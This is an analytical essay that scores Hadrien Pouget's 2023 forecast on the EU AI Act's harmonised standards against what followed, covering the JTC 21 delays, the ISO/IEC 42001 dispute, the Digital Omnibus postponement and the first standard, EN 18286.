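# Hadrien Pouget's 2023 forecast about the EU AI Act's technical standards, and how it turned out

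## What Pouget predicted in January 2023

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest product rules cover high-risk AI systems. These are systems that serve a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit, or that form part of a product covered by other EU safety laws. Lawmakers wrote these rules in broad terms and left the technical detail to standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing those standards.

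Hadrien Pouget (2023) questioned in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* whether anyone could do that job well. He was then an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and had published technical papers on verifying AI systems. His article appeared on 12 January 2023 in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security. People often remember it as a prediction that the standards would not be ready in time, and its full title, which ends with "That Do Not Exist", encourages that reading.

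The article mentions lateness only in one clause and one word of a sub-heading. Pouget mainly argued that nobody knew how to build the most capable AI systems so that they reliably respect safety and fundamental rights, or how to test whether they did, so a committee could hardly specify a method for either. If he was right, the standards could arrive on schedule and still fail.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

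*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes how EU product laws divide work between legislators and technical experts. Pouget first compiled the guide, and Holtman and Emborg updated it in 2025. Legislators set the outcome a company must achieve, while experts specify the accepted methods for achieving it and revise them as methods improve. For example, Article 9 of the Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable". A standard could specify who makes that judgement, which hazards they must consider and how they should estimate them. In food safety, experts can also set numerical limits, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million. Such limits are unlikely for AI, according to the guide, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable product types.

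A harmonised standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or their telecoms counterpart ETSI writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity. Under the text of *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that authorities must then prove that the system falls short. A company that takes its own route typically has to prove that its solution protects people at least as well.

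Getting from a request to that legal benefit takes six steps:

1. The Commission drafts a standardisation request, which lists subjects and a delivery date, and adopts it after consultation. The standards organisations can refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt the date.
2. Experts write the drafts in a technical committee. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The two organisations do not pay the experts, and a draft moves on only when the experts reach consensus.
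3. At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies gather comments and vote on the draft. A hostile response can force a rewrite and a second enquiry. The drafters can also drop whatever proved controversial, which may leave a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for.
4. The national bodies take a formal vote on the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, a draft that wins 100% approval at enquiry skips this step.
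5. CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard, or EN.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited, so a company can buy and follow one for months before gaining any legal benefit.

The Act was still a bill when Pouget wrote. The Council, where national governments sit, had just adopted its position and the European Parliament had not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022). The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) was five weeks old. Under the draft, CEN and CENELEC were to adopt standards on ten subjects by 31 January 2025: risk management, data quality and governance,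 logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Pouget wrote that the EU had "recently mandated" the work, which was slightly premature because the Commission did not adopt a final request until May 2023.

### The argument from feasibility

The two versions of the bill then in circulation called for "suitable" risk management measures and testing against "appropriate" metrics, but gave little indication of what those words meant. Pouget argued that the real decisions would therefore fall to whoever wrote the standards. They would choose the tests and set the pass mark, and in doing so decide how much innovation the EU was willing to give up for protection.

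The EU's standard-setters would also have less room for vagueness than others. NIST, the American standards agency, was preparing an AI risk management framework with only general guidance for companies to plan and document their responses to the most significant risks. But a harmonised standard has to offer an "objectively verifiable" way of complying.

Pouget saw neural networks as the obstacle to setting standards. These networks, which underlie recent advances in AI, learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, and they often learn the wrong thing. An image classifier may rely on the background of a photograph and ignore the object in front of it, or rely on pixel patterns that people can't see and that merely happened to work on the training data. Engineers had no dependable way to prevent this.

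Testing has the same problem, because a tester has to know what to look for. Researchers discovered the invisible pixel patterns only when somebody thought to check for them. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT and worked to stop it from producing dangerous content, but users got it to do so within hours. Any set of tests for "robustness" or "accuracy", two of the Commission's ten subjects, would probably have large gaps, and nobody could say beforehand where they were.

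If a system could not be made to behave as intended, regulators could fall back on human oversight, which requires people to understand why the system does what it does. Pouget did not think the available tools could provide that understanding. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, explain single decisions but not how a system decides in general. A 2020 study had shown that a developer could abuse them to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. Pouget also quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called most explainable AI of the day "nonsense".

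He concluded that engineers had no precautions to apply, not that they were neglecting known ones to save money. If the world's leading engineers had not found any, he thought a standards committee was unlikely to. In his view, writing effective AI standards "may well be an impossibility".

Pouget conceded that simpler AI techniques might be manageable, and that imperfect tools might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses if the standards were specific to the application. He also thought rules on monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would be "invaluable" for weeding out bad systems. These concessions cover a good part of the Commission's list, especially logging and quality management. He was most pessimistic about accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight, and even then only where companies use neural networks for high-risk purposes. He also made an exception for "leaps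 in knowledge within the next few years".

Even if nobody can reliably test whether a neural network respects people's rights, a committee can still write an objectively verifiable standard, which is a weakness in Pouget's argument. In its draft request, the European Commission asked for specifications based on technology, process or methodology, with verifiable criteria for compliance, and added the qualifier "to the necessary extent and taking into account the state of the art". It defined the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research still at the experimental stage. An auditor can verify that a company ran a prescribed test, kept its logs and wrote up the results without learning whether the system treats job applicants fairly. A committee could therefore satisfy the request without solving the underlying problem. Pouget warned that risk management and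 paperwork might create "a false sense of confidence", but his claim of impossibility applies only to good standards, since mediocre ones were always possible.

### Three outcomes

One possibility Pouget described was that the committee would set weak standards by falling back on existing evaluation methods, some of which companies can game. Dangerous systems would then reach the market with a presumption of conformity. He thought this "may be the most likely" result if the EU left the work entirely to the standards organisations, in which industry has a strong voice. He doesn't rank the outcomes by likelihood anywhere else in the article. His forecast is hard to apply because the Commission never left the work entirely to those organisations. It reviews each standard before citing it and sends observers to the committee's meetings.

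Another possibility was that the standards would be unhelpful or unfinished. He saw three routes to this:

- reviewers keep rejecting the drafts, and the Commission does not step in with rules of its own;
- the Act "comes into force before standards are finalized";
- vague standards somehow get past the reviewers.

On any of these routes, companies and authorities would have to manage without useful standards. Where the law requires an outside assessor, a "notified body" appointed by a national authority would have to decide what the broad legal terms mean. Elsewhere, market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that can keep a product off the market, would have to decide. Pouget expected slow, expensive, case-by-case decisions that contradicted one another. He was wrong about one institutional detail, that consultants from Ernst & Young would review the drafts. The Commission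 later decided to do the assessment itself, as Pouget and colleagues report.

In the last outcome, the EU "bites the regulatory bullet". If no suitable risk management measure exists for a complex system, the system does not meet the law, and authorities should reject it. Standards would set high, general requirements for neural networks, and developers would have to convince everyone that they had met them. Until the science improved, Europe might have to use simpler and less powerful AI. Pouget wrote that such a result was "not necessarily a bad thing". This passage is as much a recommendation as a forecast.

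The three outcomes can occur together, since a set of standards can be late, vague in some parts and weak in others. Almost anything short of sound standards delivered on time would fit at least one of them, so one coming true would be little evidence of his foresight. A fair test has to assess each claim separately.

### What can be checked

| Claim | What Pouget wrote | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
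| Timing | The Act might come into force before the standards are finished | One "if" among three |
| Cause | Missing technical knowledge stands in the way of effective standards | His central argument: "may well be an impossibility" |
| Content | Standards for high-risk neural networks would be too weak or too vague | Weak standards "may be the most likely", under a condition |
| Consequence | Dangerous systems on the market, case-by-case rulings, or a refusal to admit some systems | Depends on the outcome |

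None of these claims has a date or a probability. The timing and the cause also need to be judged separately, because a committee of unpaid experts that works by consensus can run late for reasons unrelated to neural networks, such as a late request or a dispute between national bodies. A delay of that sort would confirm the prediction about timing without supporting the argument about feasibility.

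The clause about timing is also ambiguous, because "comes into force" could refer to either of two dates. In EU law, entry into force is when a law begins to exist, and application is when a given duty binds. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that later postponed the high-risk rules.

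If Pouget meant entry into force, this part of his forecast came true, but it hardly matters. The Act entered into force six months before the deadline in the Commission's draft request, so even standards delivered on time could have missed that date. Missing it also had no consequences, because the Act's obligations for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

"In time" most probably means before the high-risk duties apply, rather than before the Act enters into force, because assessors have to manage without standards only once there are duties to assess. This reading also fits his use of "comes into force" in an April 2023 essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), where he wrote that the standards "should be ready by early 2025, before it comes into force". At the time, the Commission wanted the Act to apply 24 months after entry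 into force and the Council wanted 36, according to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Policy and Regulation* (2023). The bill was still under negotiation that April, so on either timetable it could not apply before the spring of 2025, though it could easily have entered into force well before then.

In the April essay, Pouget repeated the early 2025 date without suggesting that it would slip, which would be odd if delay were his main prediction. He also made the feasibility point more mildly, citing "legitimate concerns" about whether anyone can assess the trustworthiness of some opaque systems.

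### What others said at the time

Doubts about the standards were common in early 2023, though for different reasons. Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its regulation, called Pouget's article "terrific" in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (2023). Her own worry was regulatory capture, in which companies would use the standards process to bend the rules in their favour. She was still fairly hopeful. She thought highly of Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the European effort, and wrote that "probably something good will come out".

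Christine Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Pouget had already noted that human rights organisations were nervous about handing such questions to industry-led groups. This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if the technical problems could be solved.

The argument closest to Pouget's was in Nigel Cory's *The EU's Approach to AI Standards Is Protectionist*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published in response to the same draft request. Both writers thought nobody knew how to ensure by technical means that AI systems respect health and fundamental rights, or whether it was possible, and both expected weak or unreliable metrics. But Cory wanted more time, more experts from outside Europe, and looser requirements where the existing ones could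 not work, while Pouget had been prepared to keep the requirements and give up some of the systems.

Cory was also much blunter about the timing, calling the deadline of 31 January 2025 "unworkable". He thought it "incredibly unlikely" that the standards bodies could gather experts, agree on priorities, draft the texts, have them assessed and adopt them within two years. His prediction of a missed deadline is closer to what people now remember Pouget for than anything in the Lawfare article.

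## Two missed delivery dates, 2023 to 2025

The European Commission's target date began to slip before the Commission had formally requested any standards. It circulated a first draft request on 20 May 2022, hoping to have harmonised standards by the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. The December 2022 draft, which Pouget read, set the date at 31 January 2025. The Commission adopted the final request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, with the same ten subjects as the December draft. CEN and CENELEC, which call the request M/593, now had until 30 April 2025, according to *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a memo by Werry, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden.

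The committee, JTC 21, therefore had 23 months. On 2 May 2024, two consultants at Denmark's national standards body still expected the standards in early 2025, according to a slide in their talk (Hilding and Fischer 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*). Three months later, on the day the Act entered into force, the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the news service MLex that the work would probably take until the end of 2025, about eight months late (Brandstätter 2024, *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*).

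In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC informed the Commission of "significant delays". The same month, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported as a milestone that all the requested projects had reached the drafting stage, but only seven months remained for drafting, enquiry, voting and publication. Around November, Hallensleben moved his estimate to late 2025 or early 2026, according to Pouget and colleagues.

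In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC said the work "will extend into 2026", Kroet reported for Euronews in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. Kroet gave the due date as August 2025, although the deadline in the request then in force was 30 April. The August date may have come from an amended request that the Commission had drafted but not yet adopted. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) is dated 14 January.

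Missing the April deadline had no automatic consequences. Kroet, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission might offer companies "temporary alternative solutions" if standards were late. The outlook worsened again in May. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Act standards to be ready*, reported a new timeline on which most of the standards would arrive shortly after 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply. Those standards would cover only part of the legal requirements, with the rest expected much later.

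The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025. The new one, C(2025)3871 or M/613, covers the same ten subjects but refers to the final text of the Act and requires CEN and CENELEC to report on progress every three months instead of every six. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set the delivery date at 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although CEN-CENELEC had already said publicly that the work would run into 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, records that the standards organisations missed this date too. The second miss is therefore weak evidence of a new problem, since nobody following the work could have expected them to meet the date.

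In September the committee's secretariat briefed national officials in Brussels. Its slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), put the first mature drafts in the last quarter of 2025 and the first finished standards in the second half of 2026. They give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision.

| Date of statement | Who made it | Expected completion |
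|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Commission, first draft request | End of 2024 or early 2025 |
| December 2022 | Commission, later draft request | 31 January 2025 |
| May 2023 | Commission, adopted request | 30 April 2025 |
| May 2024 | Consultants at Danish Standards | Early 2025 |
| August 2024 | JTC 21 chair | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | JTC 21 chair | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC | Some time in 2026 |
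| May 2025 | Timeline reported by MLex | Most shortly after 2 August 2026, the rest much later |
| June 2025 | Commission, replacement request | 31 August 2025 |
| September 2025 | JTC 21 secretariat | First standards in the second half of 2026 |

In August 2024 the full set of standards was supposed to be 17 months away, but more than a year later even the first standards were still nine to fifteen months away.

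### Technical difficulty

If Pouget was right about the cause, the committee should have got stuck where nobody knew how to build or test neural networks reliably, and there is some direct evidence that it did. Unusually, JTC 21 published its internal dashboard, which ETUC attached to the September 2024 newsletter. The dashboard showed that the committee had adopted an overview report on the robustness of neural networks but still needed another document to satisfy the Commission. According to a note beside the entry, little more content was available "since this is the frontier of research at the moment". Robustness was one of the subjects Pouget had been most pessimistic about.

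Adam Leon Smith, who edited the drafts on quality management and logging, made a similar but more general point when he listed requests for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art" among the causes of delay. *Standardised bias?*, an academic article on the standards bodies' role, argues that methods for detecting and reducing bias are so unsettled that consensus may be impossible.

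Official explanations are vaguer. The European Commission called the matters "technically complex and novel" when it set the August 2025 deadline, and the JTC 21 secretariat said much the same to national officials. Neither mentioned neural networks, and a set of standards can be complex simply because it has many documents that have to fit together.

The main problem with Pouget's explanation is that the easier subjects were late too. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and which records to keep. Its drafters don't need to know how a neural network reaches a decision, and Pouget had expected documentation and record-keeping rules to be useful. Yet ETUC reported only in September 2024, sixteen months after the request, that the committee had adopted a proposal for this standard. If missing science had been the main obstacle,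 quality management should have been well ahead of robustness by then.

Pouget had also imagined reviewers repeatedly rejecting drafts. Something a little like this happened in February 2025, when the European Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts, according to its account to the European Ombudsman. MLex reported that a first Commission assessment found early drafts were far from ready for official recognition. These reviews may have added to the later delays, but the chair had already announced a delay six months before the February review.

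### Disputes over international standards

The quality management work was late for a different reason. ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, already had a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and some participants wanted Europe to use it. The argument over whether to do so delayed the start of the work by more than a year, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. One expert who sat on both the European and the international committee described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" for 42001.

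There were good reasons to resist. As Hallensleben told the investigators, 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products. The Commission also objected that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit.

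Some of the interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the European work because they preferred to settle matters at ISO. Smith called this an "oversimplification" in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns*. He mainly blamed the complexity of the work, including the need to protect fundamental rights while staying aligned with international standards. Smith was editing the quality management draft, so he was well informed but also defending his own project.

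There is little evidence that the delay was deliberate. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21, and 78 of them worked for companies or consultancies. This is good evidence of influence, but it reveals little about motive. Pushing for 42001 wasn't in itself a way to stall, since adopting a finished standard would have been faster than writing a new one. The investigation does establish that a conflict between commercial interests and the law took up a large part of the 23 months.

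JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the European context. This could have delayed the standards, because the committee generally reused international work partly to speed up delivery. But in 2024, harmonised standards that started in Europe took an average of 3.1 years to draft, compared with 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different products, but it gives no reason to think that working alone was slower.

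Fundamental rights made agreement harder whichever route the committee took. Harmonised standards had previously dealt with product safety, and the AI Act is the first law to use them to show that systems respect fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi, who represents trade unions in the process, asked Corporate Europe Observatory how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards". Part of the difficulty is the problem Pouget raised, because a tester needs some way to detect a violation. But the committee also has to consider how much bias is acceptable, which is a question of values. That question would arise even if a bank scored loan applicants with a simple formula that everyone could read.

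### The committee and its starting point

JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen, and describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Drafts advance by consensus, so every additional interest can mean another round of negotiation. The secretariat told national officials that many of the experts were also new to writing standards.

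The committees also had fewer people writing standards than their membership suggested. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and "maximum five" wrote standards. The experts are unpaid and typically cover their own travel and hotels. Organisations without a large budget found it especially hard to keep up.

The legal timetable made the work harder. The Commission took a year to turn its first draft request into an adopted one, and the experts then worked from a bill until the final Act appeared in July 2024. But JTC 21 had existed since June 2021 and had proposed a road map by January 2023, so it had time to plan, even if it could not know the exact wording it would have to support.

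### How long European standards usually take

All of these explanations assume that the AI standards were unusually slow. By European norms they were not, at least up to September 2025. On average, harmonised standards take six years, as the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) found when it reviewed the EU's standardisation law. The breakdown appears in the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025):

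- 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare and adopt a request;
- 0.1 years for the standards organisations to accept it;
- 3.1 years to draft the standard and reach agreement;
- 0.3 years to submit it to the Commission;
- 0.9 years for the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal.

By these averages, standards requested in May 2023 would be finished in about August 2026 and cited in about October 2027. The secretariat's forecast for the first standards, the second half of 2026, is close to the August date. The Commission had allowed 23 months for work that normally takes more than three years. According to CEN-CENELEC, even European standards that need no Commission review, because they have no link to EU law, take 2.6 years to draft if they start in Europe.

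Most of the causes of delay that the European Commission identified in its evaluation are ordinary, including procedural hurdles, poor-quality drafts, a growing workload and weak coordination. The Commission also found that the system struggles particularly with emerging technologies, so novelty probably matters to some extent. But standards for old technologies are delayed too. Smith notes that the revision of a cement standard, EN 197-1, had dragged on for more than a decade. Standards for the EU's medical device rules were also late. Under the radio equipment law, manufacturers had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for costly outside assessment. Smith chose these as examples of delay, so the averages are better evidence of what is normal.

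The 2025 evaluation was not available to a forecaster in January 2023, but it estimates that drafting alone took 2.9 to 5 years in the period before 2013, so two years would have been quick by the older record too. Nigel Cory had called the January 2025 deadline unworkable, largely because of the number of steps it left room for, and this reasoning was enough to reach the right answer. Smith writes that the lateness was "not a surprise" to many people involved.

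It was harder to predict whether the standards would also miss the start of the high-risk rules, because in January 2023 nobody knew when the Act would pass or how long companies would have to prepare. Under the dates lawmakers eventually chose, a standard that took the average time would have been finished almost exactly when the rules were due to apply, in August 2026, and would have taken another fourteen months to gain legal effect. So once the timetable was fixed, past experience made a shortage of cited standards likely too.

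Neither forecast requires a view about neural networks. If the missing science did delay the committee, the standards on subjects such as robustness and accuracy should take much longer than the European average. In September 2025 it was too early to tell, because no standard was yet due by that average. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, adopted that October, to speed up the work.

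## Faster procedures, a postponed law and the first standard, 2025 to 2026

By mid-October 2025, JTC 21 had missed both delivery dates, and the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than ten months. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, met from 14 to 16 October and changed the procedure for the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, they set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026, two to five months after companies were due to start complying.

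Normally, a working group of national experts negotiates each draft line by line. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each text "for information and final comments" before it went to enquiry.

The boards also made it easier to skip the formal vote. The AI standards would now need only a positive result at enquiry to skip it, rather than the usual 100% approval. This saves the time of a second ballot, but it also removes the stage at which drafters act on national bodies' comments from the enquiry. Those comments would instead go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard containing an error that a national body had already pointed out.

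One objection is that this weakens consensus, which is the main reason for trusting standards bodies with such decisions. Experts with time to join a small drafting group are more likely to have an employer who pays for it, and companies and consultancies already supplied more than half of the JTC 21 participants whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that it had consulted the groups that represent small firms, consumers and workers, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. That is a fair answer about access, but a comment is worth less if it can't change the text before publication. National bodies kept the power to vote against a draft at enquiry.

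Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint against the European Commission with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, over the transparency and inclusiveness of the work on the standards. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

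### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, a month after the boards met, the European Commission proposed to move the deadline. Its *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available, and would set a latest start date for each group of systems.

A floating start date would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, at least until the latest possible date. But companies could not have planned around an unknown date, and anyone who wanted the rules to start later would have had a reason to delay the standards.

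Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates that don't depend on the standards, so the rules could still start without them. The rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. They will apply to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

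The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, just six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June and the Council had taken its decision on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

Lawmakers cited the late standards as a reason for the postponement. In the recitals, the paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, they blamed the "delayed preparation of standards" for making compliance more burdensome than expected. They added that the delay threatened the effective application of the high-risk rules and could raise costs significantly.

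The recitals also attribute the postponement to member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Even with a full set of standards, some countries might have had nobody to enforce the rules in August 2026. It is impossible to know whether lawmakers would have moved the date because of these delays alone.

The recitals also call on the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support in place "in due time". This is weaker than the link in the original proposal, because the dates stay the same even if the Commission fails to do so. Lawmakers also added a requirement for the Commission to request further standards, "without undue delay", for products that fall under both the AI Act and another EU product law. These must build on the AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so work on them can't progress much until more of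 those exist.

### The first standard

While lawmakers were finishing the Omnibus, JTC 21 completed its first standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, work that the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 had delayed by more than a year.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026) records that the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards met. The distributor's page for the finished text, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The first standard therefore seems to have followed the ordinary procedure, even though the boards had just made it easier to skip that vote. The small drafting group could not have contributed much to the draft either, because it was ready for enquiry so soon after the boards asked for the group.

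CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It was on sale by 24 July, when BSI, the British standards body, published the notice *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC announced the standard on 30 July.

At that point the standard still had no legal effect. CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to cite it later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission did so in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Some accounts give 19 October, but *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, says that is when the Commission announced the citation.

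CEN and CENELEC finished EN 18286 about a month ahead of the average European pace, and the Commission cited it a year ahead. Submission and citation together took three months, compared with the usual fourteen-plus. The Commission had observers in the committee throughout and had reviewed the drafts in 2025, which may explain the speed.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC suggested in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which said the standard "changes everything". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a cited AI standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its system is accurate, robust or open to human oversight.

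### The other nine subjects

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal, lists the main JTC 21 projects as they stood in July 2026. The table matches them by title to the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

| Requested subject | Standard or draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
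| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | Drafts, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision) | Draft, July 2026 |
| Robustness | None listed under this name | Not listed, July 2026 |
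| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft, July 2026 |

A "draft" standard can be anything from a text that experts are still negotiating to one that has passed its enquiry and is close to publication, so some of these standards may have been much nearer to completion than others.

The lack of a listed draft on robustness may be significant, because the committee itself had placed that subject at the frontier of research on its dashboard in 2024. A draft may still have existed, since Portail Qualité names only 17 of the 35 projects then in development, and another draft may deal with robustness under a different title. The international bodies ISO and IEC have also published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which the European committee could draw on. Coverage of accuracy also seems incomplete, because the listed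 draft covers only systems that interpret images, and a standard on evaluating language systems was still under development at ISO and IEC.

The order of completion slightly supports Pouget's explanation. Quality management, one of the subjects he had thought manageable, came first despite the long dispute over 42001. But the standard for logging, which he had also thought manageable, was still a draft. As of July 2026, none of the unfinished standards had taken longer than the European average, so their lateness up to then needs no special explanation. The order of completion would be better evidence for Pouget if logging and risk management were finished soon and robustness and accuracy took years longer.

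### Scoring the timing claim

Whether Pouget was right about the timing depends on the deadline used and on what counts as finished. The next table compares six dates with the adoption of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, its citation on 14 October, and the state of the remaining standards at the end of July. Gaps are rounded to the nearest month.

| Deadline | First standard adopted | First standard cited | Remaining standards |
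|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 23 late | 26 late | At least 24 late |
| First delivery date, 30 April 2025 | 14 late | 17 late | At least 15 late |
| Second delivery date, 31 August 2025 | 10 late | 13 late | At least 11 late |
| Original application date, 2 August 2026 | 1 early | 2 late | Missed |
| New date for Annex III, 2 December 2027 | 17 early | 14 early | Open |
| New date for Annex I, 2 August 2028 | 25 early | 22 early | Open |

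The standards missed the first three dates by a wide margin, but none of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems began on those dates, so missing them is weak evidence for or against Pouget's forecast.

Until the last week of July 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC was presenting EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the Act, but the Commission had not yet cited it. If lawmakers had not postponed the date, companies would have had to meet the requirements without any standard that gave them a presumption of conformity. Pouget's timing claim was therefore correct on the original timetable.

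Pouget's forecast is still undecided on the amended timetable. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the event he described, companies having to comply without standards, has not happened. It would be unfair to count this against him, since lawmakers moved the date partly to prevent that event, but too generous to count the forecast as correct.

Whether the remaining standards meet the new dates depends largely on how quickly the Commission cites them. If JTC 21 meets its target and finishes them at the end of 2026, the Commission would cite them around March 2028 at the average European pace. That would be too late for hiring and credit systems but in time for AI in regulated products. At the pace of EN 18286, the Commission would cite them in spring 2027, and even a standard finished in late August 2027 could meet the December date. But one quick citation is weak evidence that the others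 will be as quick, particularly since quality management may be easier to review than accuracy or bias. Companies also need time to adapt their systems once they know which standards count.

### What happened instead of his consequences

Pouget mentioned that the Commission could avoid a gap by stepping in with its own rules. Under the Act, if the standards organisations miss a deadline, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The organisations had missed two deadlines, but the European Union's amending law lists common specifications among the things that were delayed, so by July 2026 the Commission had not used them to fill the gap.

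Perhaps the Commission expected the standards to arrive soon enough. Another reason, which fits Pouget's argument, is that common specifications would have to answer the same technical questions as the standards, and if nobody knows how to test a system for robustness, Commission officials don't know either.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws. A month later, guidance is due for companies on monitoring their systems after sale. These documents can help companies interpret the law, but they create no presumption of conformity. For machinery, the Commission will go beyond guidance and write AI safety requirements into the separate law on machines. Lawmakers made that change to avoid overlapping rules, not because standards were missing.

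The slow, inconsistent, case-by-case decisions that Pouget expected have not happened either, because authorities have had no high-risk duties to enforce. He also assumed that there would be assessors and authorities to make such decisions, but by the summer of 2026 member states were behind on setting those up as well.

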